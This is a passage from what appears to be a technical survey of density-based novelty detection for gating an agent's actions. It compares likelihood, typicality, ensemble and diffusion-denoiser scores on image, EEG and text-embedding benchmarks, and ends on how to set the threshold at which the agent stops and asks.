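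Numerical error is another obstacle. An error of 0.02 bits per dimension hardly matters when comparing average likelihoods, but it amounts to 43 nats for a small colour image. If the error varied by that much between models, the variation would be nearly as large as the disagreement that WAIC needs in the worked example. All the models should therefore use the same solver settings and the same random draws for a given input, including the noise added to the pixels.

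Other recent work measures disagreement between the models' outputs, which doesn't require a likelihood. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared ways to quantify uncertainty in models that label every pixel of an image. Ensembles, including ensembles of diffusion models, were best at detecting unfamiliar images, and a simple ensemble of ordinary segmentation networks also did surprisingly well. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) measures disagreement as the variance of the actions that several diffusion models output for a robot that sutures wounds.

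Samples from a diffusion model vary even when there is no uncertainty about its parameters. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore tracks how parameter uncertainty spreads through the denoising steps and leaves out the random noise added at each step. Without this separation, a gate could stop the agent in a familiar situation just because several actions are good.

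When labels are available, training a classifier on them may help more than adding density models. In Ren and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, averaging the predictions of five image classifiers gave an AUROC of 0.937, while WAIC with five density models gave 0.146. A single classifier already reached 0.910, so ensembling explains only a small part of the difference.

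## What each correction assumes about unfamiliar inputs

A detector built only from familiar data must rely on an assumption about the inputs it should catch. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best ranking is by q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the familiar source and q is the density of the unfamiliar one. A density model can estimate p, but familiar data contain no information about q.

### Why the exact density may not be the best detector

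*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates the problem with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution with mean 2. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density increases with the input, so the best rule is to flag large values, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking by the exact familiar density gives only 0.855, because it also flags very negative values, which the unfamiliar source almost never produces. Ranking by the density of a wrong model that places the familiar mean at −2 brings the AUROC back to 0.921.

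The wrong model does well only because its error happens to suit this unfamiliar source. If the unfamiliar readings have a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC is 0.145, while the exact density still gives 0.855. If unfamiliar readings come equally often from both sides, ranking by low density is the best possible rule.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They needed familiar data with a known density, so they sampled it from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a second Glow on 40,000 of the samples. The second model fitted the samples worse than their true source, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. A model that fits familiar data better therefore doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better.

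### The unfamiliar source behind each score

The lemma also works in reverse. Take any novelty score s(x) and define a source with the density

$$q_s(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{s(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, provided it is finite. The ratio q_s/p rises with s, so s is the best possible test against this source. Choosing a score therefore means choosing an unfamiliar source, even if the engineer never thinks of it that way. For raw likelihood, s is −log p and the source is uniform. For a likelihood ratio, it is the background model itself. (The source is not unique, because any increasing function of s gives the same ranking.)

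| Score | Stand-in for the unfamiliar density | An input that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | Uniform over all pixel values | A plain grey image |
| Ratio to a noisy-copy model | Familiar images with some random pixels | Letters, for a model of clothing with too little noise |
| Likelihood minus compressed length | Images that a compressor stores in few bits | A cluttered scene, for a model of simpler images |
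| Likelihood band | Familiar inputs, reweighted towards extreme likelihoods | House numbers with a little added noise |
| WAIC | A density that grows with model disagreement | A simple image on which all the models agree |

The noisy-copy method works if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in roughly the way noisy copies do. Choi, Yoon and colleagues found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that methods trained on perturbed copies of the data fail on some unfamiliar datasets.

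A likelihood band tests only an input's likelihood. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers have likelihoods above the band, and adding noise of about 1.6 brightness levels moves them below it. Less noise should therefore put them in the middle of the band, although they would look almost unchanged to a person. Morningstar and colleagues use more statistics than the likelihood alone, but summing the log-densities of these statistics amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the values of each statistic.

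WAIC's novelty score is the variance of the log-likelihood across the ensemble minus the mean log-likelihood, so its stand-in density is proportional to the exponential of the variance. An error that all the models share, such as a bias toward simple images, does not increase this variance.

Zhang and colleagues proved that every test of a single input has a blind spot, so adding another score to the table would not help. For example, raw likelihood is at chance against a source that draws two standard normal values and gives the second the same sign as the first, because changing the sign does not change the likelihood. The likelihood band is also at chance here. Zhang and colleagues state that this happens whenever raw likelihood is at chance, but there are exceptions. If unfamiliar likelihoods have the same centre as familiar ones and a wider spread, raw likelihood can have an AUROC of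 0.5 while the band does better.

### When subtracting a second term helps

*Resultant* asks when a correction improves on raw likelihood. For a novelty score N, it compares the average gap between unfamiliar and familiar inputs with the gap for raw likelihood:

$$G(N) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[N(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[N(x)], \qquad A(N) = G(N) - G(-\log p)$$

A positive advantage A means that the correction widens the gap. (The paper uses scores that are higher for familiar inputs and subtracts in the opposite order, which gives the same values.) For a background model p₀, the novelty score is log p₀(x) − log p(x). The main model cancels out of the advantage:

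$$A_{\text{background}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\log p_0(x)]$$

For a compressor, the score is −log p(x) − C(x), with the compressed length C in the same units as the log-likelihood:

$$A_{\text{complexity}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[C(x)]$$

Subtracting the compressed length widens the gap in scores only if unfamiliar inputs compress better than familiar ones. Compressed length doesn't depend on the training data, so swapping the familiar and unfamiliar datasets exactly reverses the correction's effect on the gap. For example, if the correction widens the gap for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, it narrows the gap by the same amount for a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

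The paper's description of this method has a sign error. The paper says that a high value of log p(x) + C(x) indicates an unfamiliar input, but under its formulas a high value indicates a familiar one.

For WAIC, the advantage is the average variance on unfamiliar inputs minus the average variance on familiar ones, plus a term for how far the single comparison model differs from the ensemble's mean. The paper describes higher variance on unfamiliar inputs as a reasonable expectation that is hard to prove. With only five models, it also can't rule out that the extra term is negative.

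The advantage compares averages, so it does not determine the AUROC. With the local pixel model of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, subtraction shrank the average gap for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.21 to 0.11 bits per dimension, an advantage of −0.10, yet the AUROC rose sharply. The two models' likelihoods vary together from image to image, and subtraction removes much of this shared variation, so the smaller gap separates the two datasets better.

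Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem consider when a ratio works at all, regardless of how well raw likelihood does. The entropy of the unfamiliar source q cancels in the average ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

This may explain why ratios succeed where raw likelihood fails, but it isn't sufficient. If the main model matches the familiar source p* perfectly, the ratio ranks the two sources correctly on average only if

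$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) < \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_0)$$

The background model must therefore not fit the unfamiliar source too badly. In the earlier example, familiar values have a standard deviation of 1 and unfamiliar values have one of 0.5. If the background model's standard deviation is 2, the left side is 0.918 nats per value and the right side is 0.636, so the ratio still ranks the unfamiliar values as more familiar. A background model corrects the ranking if its standard deviation is below 1 and leaves it reversed if it is above 1. Adding independent noise to the familiar values widens their distribution, so a background model trained on noisy copies would leave the ranking reversed even if both models fit their training distributions perfectly.

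*Resultant* tries to avoid the compressor's weakness with a complexity measure that peaks at the average complexity of familiar images and falls on both sides, so unusually simple and unusually complex images both count as more novel. The paper presents this as a way to guarantee a positive advantage, but the guarantee holds only if unfamiliar images lie further from that average than familiar ones do. The full method also fits the autoencoder's code distribution to familiar data. With an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for traffic signs only from 0.395 to 0.530.

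### Changing coordinates can reorder densities

Even a perfect model of the familiar data would not determine which inputs are anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that an invertible change of coordinates should not affect which inputs count as anomalous, because it loses no information. A distance is equally unusual whether it is recorded in metres or as a logarithm. But stretching the scale around a point divides the density there by the stretching factor, according to the change-of-variables formula.

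Suppose a robot's battery charge u, as a share of capacity, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in familiar operation. One engineer records u, another −ln u, and a third −ln(1 − u), a logarithmic scale for the charge already used. The table compares a nearly empty battery (u = 0.01) with a nearly full one (u = 0.99). Atypicality is the distance of −log p from the entropy. The last column assumes an unfamiliar source with density 2u on the original scale, which makes higher charges more likely.

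| Recorded value | Density, empty / full | Atypicality, empty / full | Ratio q/p, empty / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 1.98 |
| −ln u | 0.01 / 0.99 | 3.61 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 1.98 |
| −ln(1 − u) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 3.61 | 0.02 / 1.98 |

If each engineer flags the 5% of familiar readings with the lowest density, the second flags charges below 5% and the third flags charges above 95%. The first has no basis for choosing which readings to flag, because all the densities are equal. Typicality also depends on the scale, but the likelihood ratio does not, because changing the scale divides q and p by the same factor.

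Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make density rank inputs in almost any order. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, one such change makes the new density equal to that score everywhere, and it only has to alter one of the input's values.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Two flows could both turn familiar images into perfect Gaussian noise, yet differ in which of two images they place near the centre. The result of a test that examines a flow's noise vector, such as that of Bomatter and colleagues, therefore depends partly on which flow training happens to find.

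Le Lan and Dinh generate an image of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' range, so the two groups have the same density. Low-density and typicality tests both flag only the grey pixels, whereas a person would pick out the white ones. The grey pixels are rarer, so the example mainly shows that people judge anomalies by how different they look as well as by how often they occur.

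The argument applies only to densities, because relabelling discrete inputs does not change their probabilities. PixelCNN assigns actual probabilities to images and still gives house numbers higher probabilities than photographs, so the choice of coordinates can't fully explain this fault. Le Lan and Dinh reply that discrete data involve arbitrary choices too, such as how to divide text into words. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. A model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be more useful for detecting other animals.

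### Estimation error or the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues, who blame the fault on estimation error, object that if the source of CIFAR-10 never produces images of house numbers, the true density of those images is zero, and no change of coordinates can make it positive. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels would make the true density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the sources of the two datasets overlap.

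The estimation error they describe could be tiny. In their example, a million images are equally likely, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 impossible ones. Each impossible image is then more probable than any possible one, yet the average log-likelihood of the possible images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more probable than any possible image.

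The published Glow figures imply a much smaller error for house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN needs about 6,320 bits to encode a typical house-number image, so there are effectively at most about 2^6320 such images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each one a probability of about 2^−7340. Together they get about 2^−1020 of that model's total probability, so removing this share would not measurably improve its fit to photographs.

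Training to maximize likelihood therefore barely penalizes the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the architecture or the training objective instead. When they trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of chosen unfamiliar images, it still fit familiar ones well. But this training again requires unfamiliar examples.

To show that the typical set is an arbitrary choice, Zhang and colleagues consider a long sequence of ones and zeros in which each value is one with probability 75%. For 100 values, the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 ones, so it excludes the most probable sequence, which is all ones. Replacing a sequence that has 75 ones with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size but raises its total probability, because the all-ones sequence is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as probable.

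This argument leaves out the sequence's probability under an alternative source, which the Neyman–Pearson ratio includes. Suppose the values come from a sensor that can get stuck at one. A stuck sensor always produces all ones, while a working one does so with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Even if only one sequence in a billion comes from a stuck sensor, an all-ones sequence is about 3,000 times as likely to come from a stuck sensor as from a working one. Rejecting it is sensible because engineers know that sensors can fail this way.

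*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* goes further and argues that even a perfect density is the wrong quantity for detection. A detector needs the odds that an input is unfamiliar, which by Bayes' rule are q(x)/p(x) times the prior odds, and a density model supplies only p(x). Typicality does not solve this problem, because it depends on which property of the input the engineer measures. For Gaussian noise with 3,072 values, the origin is highly atypical in length but has the expected average of 0. A vector of all ones has the expected length of 55.4, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

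### Testing for particular kinds of novelty

These objections allow for any coordinates and any source of unfamiliar inputs, but an engineer usually knows something about both. For example, sensors report distances in metres and temperatures in degrees, and an engineer has no reason to distort these scales in a way that makes a detector fail. Järve and colleagues accept that density-based detection depends on the space in which the model measures density. The engineer can therefore choose a space where unfamiliar inputs are plausibly uniformly distributed, such as a space of learned features.

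This reply is stronger for short lists of readings than for images. Le Lan and Dinh note that cameras and image processing already transform their inputs in ways that engineers may not fully understand. Many cameras brighten dark areas with a curve close to y = x^(1/2.2), where x is the brightness from 0 to 1. This curve lowers the log-density of an image of brightness 0.05 by 1.26 nats per value relative to an image of brightness 0.5. The difference is about 13 nats over ten readings, but about 3,900 nats over the 3,072 values of a small colour image. That is larger than the gap between house numbers and photographs under Glow, which is about 2,300 nats.

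The engineer also doesn't need to know the unfamiliar density exactly. In the example with two bell curves, flagging large readings is the best rule for an upward shift of any size. An engineer who knows that a worn bearing makes a motor run hotter can therefore choose a temperature test without knowing how much hotter. Bomatter and colleagues similarly restrict the problem by testing the noise vector for only two kinds of departure from Gaussian noise. Their test can miss fog, but its assumptions are explicit, so an engineer can check them against the conditions a robot is likely to meet.

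If several kinds of novelty are plausible, the engineer can average the densities of K background models:

$$N(x) = \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{0,k}(x)\right) - \log p(x)$$

For any input, this score is at most log K below the score from whichever background model fits the input best. With three models that is 1.1 nats, negligible next to gaps of thousands. The background models must not fit familiar images better than the main model does, or those images will look novel too. Each must also describe a realistic alternative. To recognise that a building is unfamiliar, a robot would need a background model trained on footage from many other buildings, because neither random noise nor a file compressor describes how buildings differ.

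## Choosing the model family and the features in which density is measured

Most of the known failures of raw likelihood involve Glow, PixelCNN++ or small autoencoders. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give little evidence that the likelihoods of diffusion and flow-matching models rank unfamiliar images correctly, even though these models produce far better images.

### Likelihoods from newer image generators

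Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on each of three datasets. *SCOPED* reprints diffusion results that Heng, Thiery and Soh published in 2024. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues tested diffusion likelihoods again in *EigenScore* (2025). The table compares raw-likelihood AUROCs with those that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for Glow in 2020.

| Familiar set | Unfamiliar set | Glow, 2020 | Diffusion, 2024 | Diffusion, 2025 | Flow matching, 2026 |
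|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.105 | 0.753 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.53 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.814 | 0.507 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.635 | 0.980 |

The 2024 and 2026 results look much like Glow's. The 2025 results seem better on house numbers but are far worse on the easy pair in the last row, so the likelihoods behind them are probably inaccurate. The cause may be that Shoushtari and colleagues trained their models in one diffusion framework and computed the likelihoods with code from another. Subtracting the PNG length from these likelihoods changed no AUROC by more than 0.02. In the 2024 results, the same subtraction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.091 to 0.921 and lowered the one for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.080.

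An ensemble doesn't correct the novelty scores of flow matching models either. Using WAIC with five models, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.332 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, WAIC lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.745. The variance across the five models was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images.

Diffusion likelihoods are also much slower to compute than Glow's, so there is little reason to replace Glow with a diffusion model just for its likelihood. But a diffusion model contains a denoiser, which several newer scores use directly.

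### Slope and curvature from a denoiser

Given a noisy image y = x + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, the ideal denoising network outputs D(y), the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Two identities connect this output to p_σ, the density of noisy images:

$$D(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x \mid y) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D(y)}{\partial y} = \sigma^2\left(I + \sigma^2\,\nabla^2\log p_\sigma(y)\right)$$

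The first identity gives the slope of the log-density from the network's correction to the image. The second gives the curvature from how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. These changes also give the posterior covariance, which measures how much the plausible clean images differ from one another. A detector can therefore estimate slope and curvature without computing the density itself.

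SCOPED, the method that *SCOPED* introduces, divides the squared slope by the total curvature:

$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)}$$

For data drawn from p, the numerator and the denominator have the same average, so T should be close to 1 for familiar inputs. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 values, T is the squared distance from the origin divided by 3,072. It is 1 for a typical sample, give or take 0.026, and 0 at the origin. Samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 get about 0.25, so the method flags them as novel, although raw likelihood ranks them as more familiar than typical samples. But in this example T is the log-likelihood on another scale, so it misses the same novel inputs as a likelihood band.

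T is not always close to 1 on real data, so SCOPED fits a smooth one-dimensional density to the values of T for familiar images and flags values that are rare under it. It does this at two noise levels and keeps the higher novelty score. Computing the full matrix of derivatives J would be slow, so SCOPED estimates its trace with vᵀJv, where v is a random vector. The average of vᵀJv over random vectors is the trace. The whole score takes about as much computation as four network evaluations.

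In the image tests, the diffusion model was trained only on CelebA. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, its photographs affect the score only through the fitted density of T, and the argument that T should be near 1 no longer applies. SCOPED is still loosely a density score. It works like density of states estimation, with T as the statistic.

The AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.814 against SVHN, 0.940 against CelebA and 0.477 against CIFAR-100. Using the best single noise level for each pair would have raised the SVHN result to 0.964 and the CIFAR-100 result to 0.768, but finding that level requires unfamiliar images. The method also separated recordings of different simulated robot tasks.

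### Posterior covariance

EigenScore flags images for which the posterior covariance is large. It nudges the noisy image in opposite directions, compares the denoiser's two outputs, and repeats this until it finds the directions in which the output changes most. It then sums the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance, averages the sum over repeated noise draws, and combines the results from several noise levels after standardising each on familiar data.

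Shoushtari and colleagues prove that a denoiser trained on familiar images does no better on unfamiliar images than a denoiser trained on the unfamiliar ones. They also argue that the first denoiser must make larger errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but their proof does not rule out smaller errors.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show when this happens. Let V be the lowest average error that any denoiser could achieve on a source, and let M be the extra error on unfamiliar images from having trained on the wrong source. Then

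$$\text{error}_{\text{unfamiliar}} - \text{error}_{\text{familiar}} = (V_{\text{unfamiliar}} - V_{\text{familiar}}) + M, \qquad M \ge 0$$

This resembles the entropy explanation for reversed likelihoods, because an unfamiliar source that is easy enough to denoise produces smaller errors despite the penalty for a poor fit. For example, for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, M offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage, so the denoisers made smaller errors on its house numbers than on photographs.

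Two examples with a single value show how reconstruction error and posterior variance can differ. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each cell gives the average for familiar inputs first.

| Familiar source | Unfamiliar source | Reconstruction error | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | Bell curve, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
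| Either −1 or +1 | Always 0 | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.61 |

Reconstruction error ranks both pairs incorrectly. Posterior variance ranks the second pair correctly, because a noisy value near 0 could have come from either −1 or +1. It cannot rank the first pair, because the log-density of a bell curve has the same curvature everywhere. EigenScore is therefore a density score only in that it measures the curvature of a log-density, and it ignores how high the density is. It can work when familiar data form clusters and unfamiliar inputs fall between them.

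The noise level matters too. In the second example, halving the noise corrects the reconstruction errors, which become 0.07 for familiar values and 0.64 for unfamiliar ones. Very heavy noise removes the signal from posterior variance, because the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the familiar data for every input, as Javid and colleagues derive. Shoushtari and colleagues mistakenly state that every eigenvalue approaches σ². For the familiar bell curve, the posterior variance is σ²/(1 + σ²), which approaches 1.

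EigenScore's published average AUROC of 0.869 over 12 dataset pairs is too high for a detector built only from familiar data. Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation sets that included 500 unfamiliar images. With the same settings for every pair, the average was 0.834. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. However, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a pair on which most other scores are near chance, was still 0.869.

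### Combining reconstruction error with feature sensitivity

DUO keeps reconstruction error but adds a measurement from inside the denoiser. At each of three noise levels, it shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, and records how the features in one intermediate layer change. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these responses. This takes 192 evaluations, and reconstruction error takes five more. DUO standardises both scores on familiar images, then adds them with weights γ and 1 − γ.

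The detector needs no unfamiliar data to choose the layer or the weights. It rotates familiar images or flips them upside down, then selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. This is reasonable for a forward-facing camera, but a downward-facing camera on a drone may see the same scene from any angle, so rotated copies would not be unfamiliar. When Javid and colleagues used one unfamiliar dataset to help choose the layer and noise levels, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

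They also compared the newer scores on the same 12 pairs. The evaluation counts for likelihood and SCOPED come from *SCOPED*.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | Average of 12 pairs | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 | 0.584 | 1,000 |
| SCOPED | 0.658 | 0.553 | 0.821 | 0.756 | about 4 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.838 | 7,000 |
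| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.897 | 197 |

The likelihood row repeats the doubtful 2025 figures, which exaggerate how well likelihood detects house numbers. Each test used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01 to 0.02. DUO's lead over EigenScore on house numbers is much larger than that, but their difference on CIFAR-100 is too small to distinguish from sampling error. DUO also did well on larger images, detecting animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999 using a model of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 0.532 for EigenScore.

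Reconstruction error depends on the slope of the log-density, but the sensitivity of a hidden layer has no fixed relation to density, so DUO is no longer a density score.

The number of evaluations is only a rough guide to speed. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, DUO took 0.28 seconds per image and EigenScore took 9.48. DiffPath, Heng and colleagues' own detector, needs only ten evaluations but took 0.29 seconds, because its evaluations must run one after another while DUO's can run in parallel. A robot's onboard computer can do less in parallel, so DUO could lose this advantage there.

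### A comparison on brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In August 2026, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* compared several novelty scores on EEG recordings, using one flow-matching model per dataset. Each input contains 3,800 values (19 channels sampled 100 times per second for two seconds), about as many as a small colour image.

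The main dataset contains recordings from more than 2,300 people. The benchmark creates unfamiliar inputs by altering held-out recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as using the wrong sampling rate or mixing up electrodes. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore come from the same people and differ only in the alteration. The table gives AUROCs for six of the 15 alterations. The last column uses the confidence of a separate classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal.

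| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise-vector test | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.383 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 | 0.549 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 | 0.526 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.517 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 | 0.446 |
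| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Likelihood fails on these recordings much as it does on images, because weakening the high frequencies makes a recording smoother and so raises its likelihood. Typicality corrects this error but hardly detects weakened low frequencies, which leave the likelihood close to that of familiar recordings. On the second dataset, of 1,122 people, the averages were 0.51 for likelihood, 0.74 for typicality, 0.84 for density of states estimation and 0.91 for the noise-vector test.

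The noise-vector test performs best on both datasets, but two of its developers also designed the benchmark, and the alterations may favour it. Filtering and resampling directly change the correlations between neighbouring readings, and half of the test checks for correlations in the noise vector. However, a small experiment with real differences between people also supports the test. The researchers trained on one person's recordings and scored new ones from that person and eight others. Only the noise-vector test clearly separated the first person from the others.

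They also varied the amount of training data, using recordings sampled at 200 Hz as the unfamiliar inputs. The noise-vector test worked well even with only 125 training segments. Raw likelihood got worse as the training set grew, so a better model of familiar data made the reversal stronger.

The benchmark also measures whether refusing unfamiliar inputs helps the classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on ordinary recordings but 67.5% on an equal mixture of ordinary recordings and copies sampled at 200 Hz. Rejecting inputs with the noise-vector test raised accuracy on the mixture to 80.7%, but the classifier then answered only 49.5% of cases. Rejecting inputs with low classifier confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. Using both methods raised it to 84.1%, because classifier confidence also identifies familiar recordings that are hard to classify.

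### Density in the features of a pretrained network

An engineer can pass each input through a pretrained network and fit a density model to the features it outputs instead of to the pixels. A network that has learned to recognise objects can largely ignore whether neighbouring pixels match, so being easy to predict does less to raise a smooth image's density. There are also far fewer features than pixels, an advantage shared by short tables of sensor readings. Kirichenko and colleagues got a large improvement by replacing pixels with features, which is consistent with this reasoning.

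If two inputs have the same features, every density model on those features gives them the same score. The best possible detector on features therefore can't beat the best possible detector on raw inputs. Features help only because real density models on pixels fall far short of the best possible detector.

An appendix to the EEG benchmark shows that a density score computed on the classifier's features can miss some changes in the input. It fits a Gaussian to the features for each class and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, meaning the distance from the class average after adjusting for how much the features vary in each direction. This is a density score because the squared distance is a constant minus twice the Gaussian's log-density. On the main dataset, the AUROC was 0.851 for a different reference electrode and 0.775 for shuffled channels, but only 0.500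 to 0.541 for weakened high frequencies, probably because the classifier makes little use of them.

When frequencies below 8 Hz were weakened, the AUROC fell to 0.285 on the first dataset and 0.153 on the second. The altered recordings were closer to the class averages than ordinary recordings. Weakening part of the signal may shrink the features towards the dense centre of the Gaussian, so engineers who use features still need to check both tails of the score distribution.

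Before fitting any density, an engineer can check whether the features discard information by adding fog, blur or sensor noise to familiar frames. The engineer then compares how far the features move with the usual difference between two familiar frames. If the features hardly move, that condition needs a separate check on the pixels. The choice of network also matters, because a network trained to give the same answer in bright and dim light may discard a lighting change that confuses the robot's controller.

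### Typicality in text embeddings

Text encoders turn a sentence into a vector of features called an embedding. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to detect harmful prompts to a language model without training on any harmful examples. Its method, T3, learns what harmless prompts look like from about 40,000 examples and flags any prompt that deviates strongly from them as a possible threat.

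In a preliminary test with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the safe embeddings formed a thin shell around their average, like samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian. Plain distance from that average detected toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance. The directions in which safe texts vary are evidently more informative than the radius of the shell.

The full T3 method describes each prompt by its nearest neighbours under three encoders, so it measures density locally, unlike the typicality test for images. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every safe example, with a radius equal to the distance to that example's k-th nearest neighbour. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many contain it. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under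 test, and records whether this ball contains any safe examples and what share of them. This gives four numbers per encoder, or 12 in total. T3 fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to these numbers for safe prompts, and uses the fitted model to compute the novelty score.

A gate that receives one prompt at a time would need a stored set of other prompts to set the size of the second ball. The result could depend on which prompts are in that set.

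At a threshold that caught 95% of harmful texts, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive tweets. The best competing methods flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. However, the safe prompts in these tests were instructions and questions written for an assistant, so T3 may partly have learned to tell tweets from instructions. Stronger evidence comes from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, on which Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than with traditional methods. Even so, T3 could miss a harmful request whose ordinary wording gives it a typical embedding, and it could flag an unusual but harmless one.

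Running the check every 20 tokens while a language model wrote its answers added less than 6% to the computing time. This is practical for an agent that acts on generated text, because the check can stop an answer before it is complete.

### Starting points by type of input

The options below are first choices to test, and costs are per input.

| Input | Model | Score or correction | Running cost |
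|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of sensor readings | Small flow | Raw likelihood | One pass through a small network |
| EEG or vibration recording | Flow matching | Noise-vector test, with density of states estimation as a second opinion | About 100 evaluations |
| Camera image, suitable pretrained network available | Simple density model on features | Raw likelihood, plus a pixel check for conditions the features miss | One pass through the pretrained network |
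| Camera image, no suitable pretrained network | Glow | Density of states estimation, or a ratio to a model of general images | One pass, or two for the ratio |
| Camera image, diffusion model already trained | Diffusion | DUO, or SCOPED if time is short | 197 evaluations, or about 4 |
| Prompt to a general assistant | Three text encoders | Nearest-neighbour typicality (T3) | Three encoder passes and a neighbour search |
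| Text for a fine-tuned language model | Fine-tuned and original models | Likelihood ratio | One pass through each model |

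## Setting the threshold that stops the agent

A gate has to turn its novelty score into a decision to let the agent act or to make it ask. The right decision depends on how likely the input is to be unfamiliar and on what each mistake costs. Suppose that asking costs c, acting on an unfamiliar input causes an expected loss L, and acting on a familiar one costs nothing. The agent should then ask when

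$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)\cdot L > c$$

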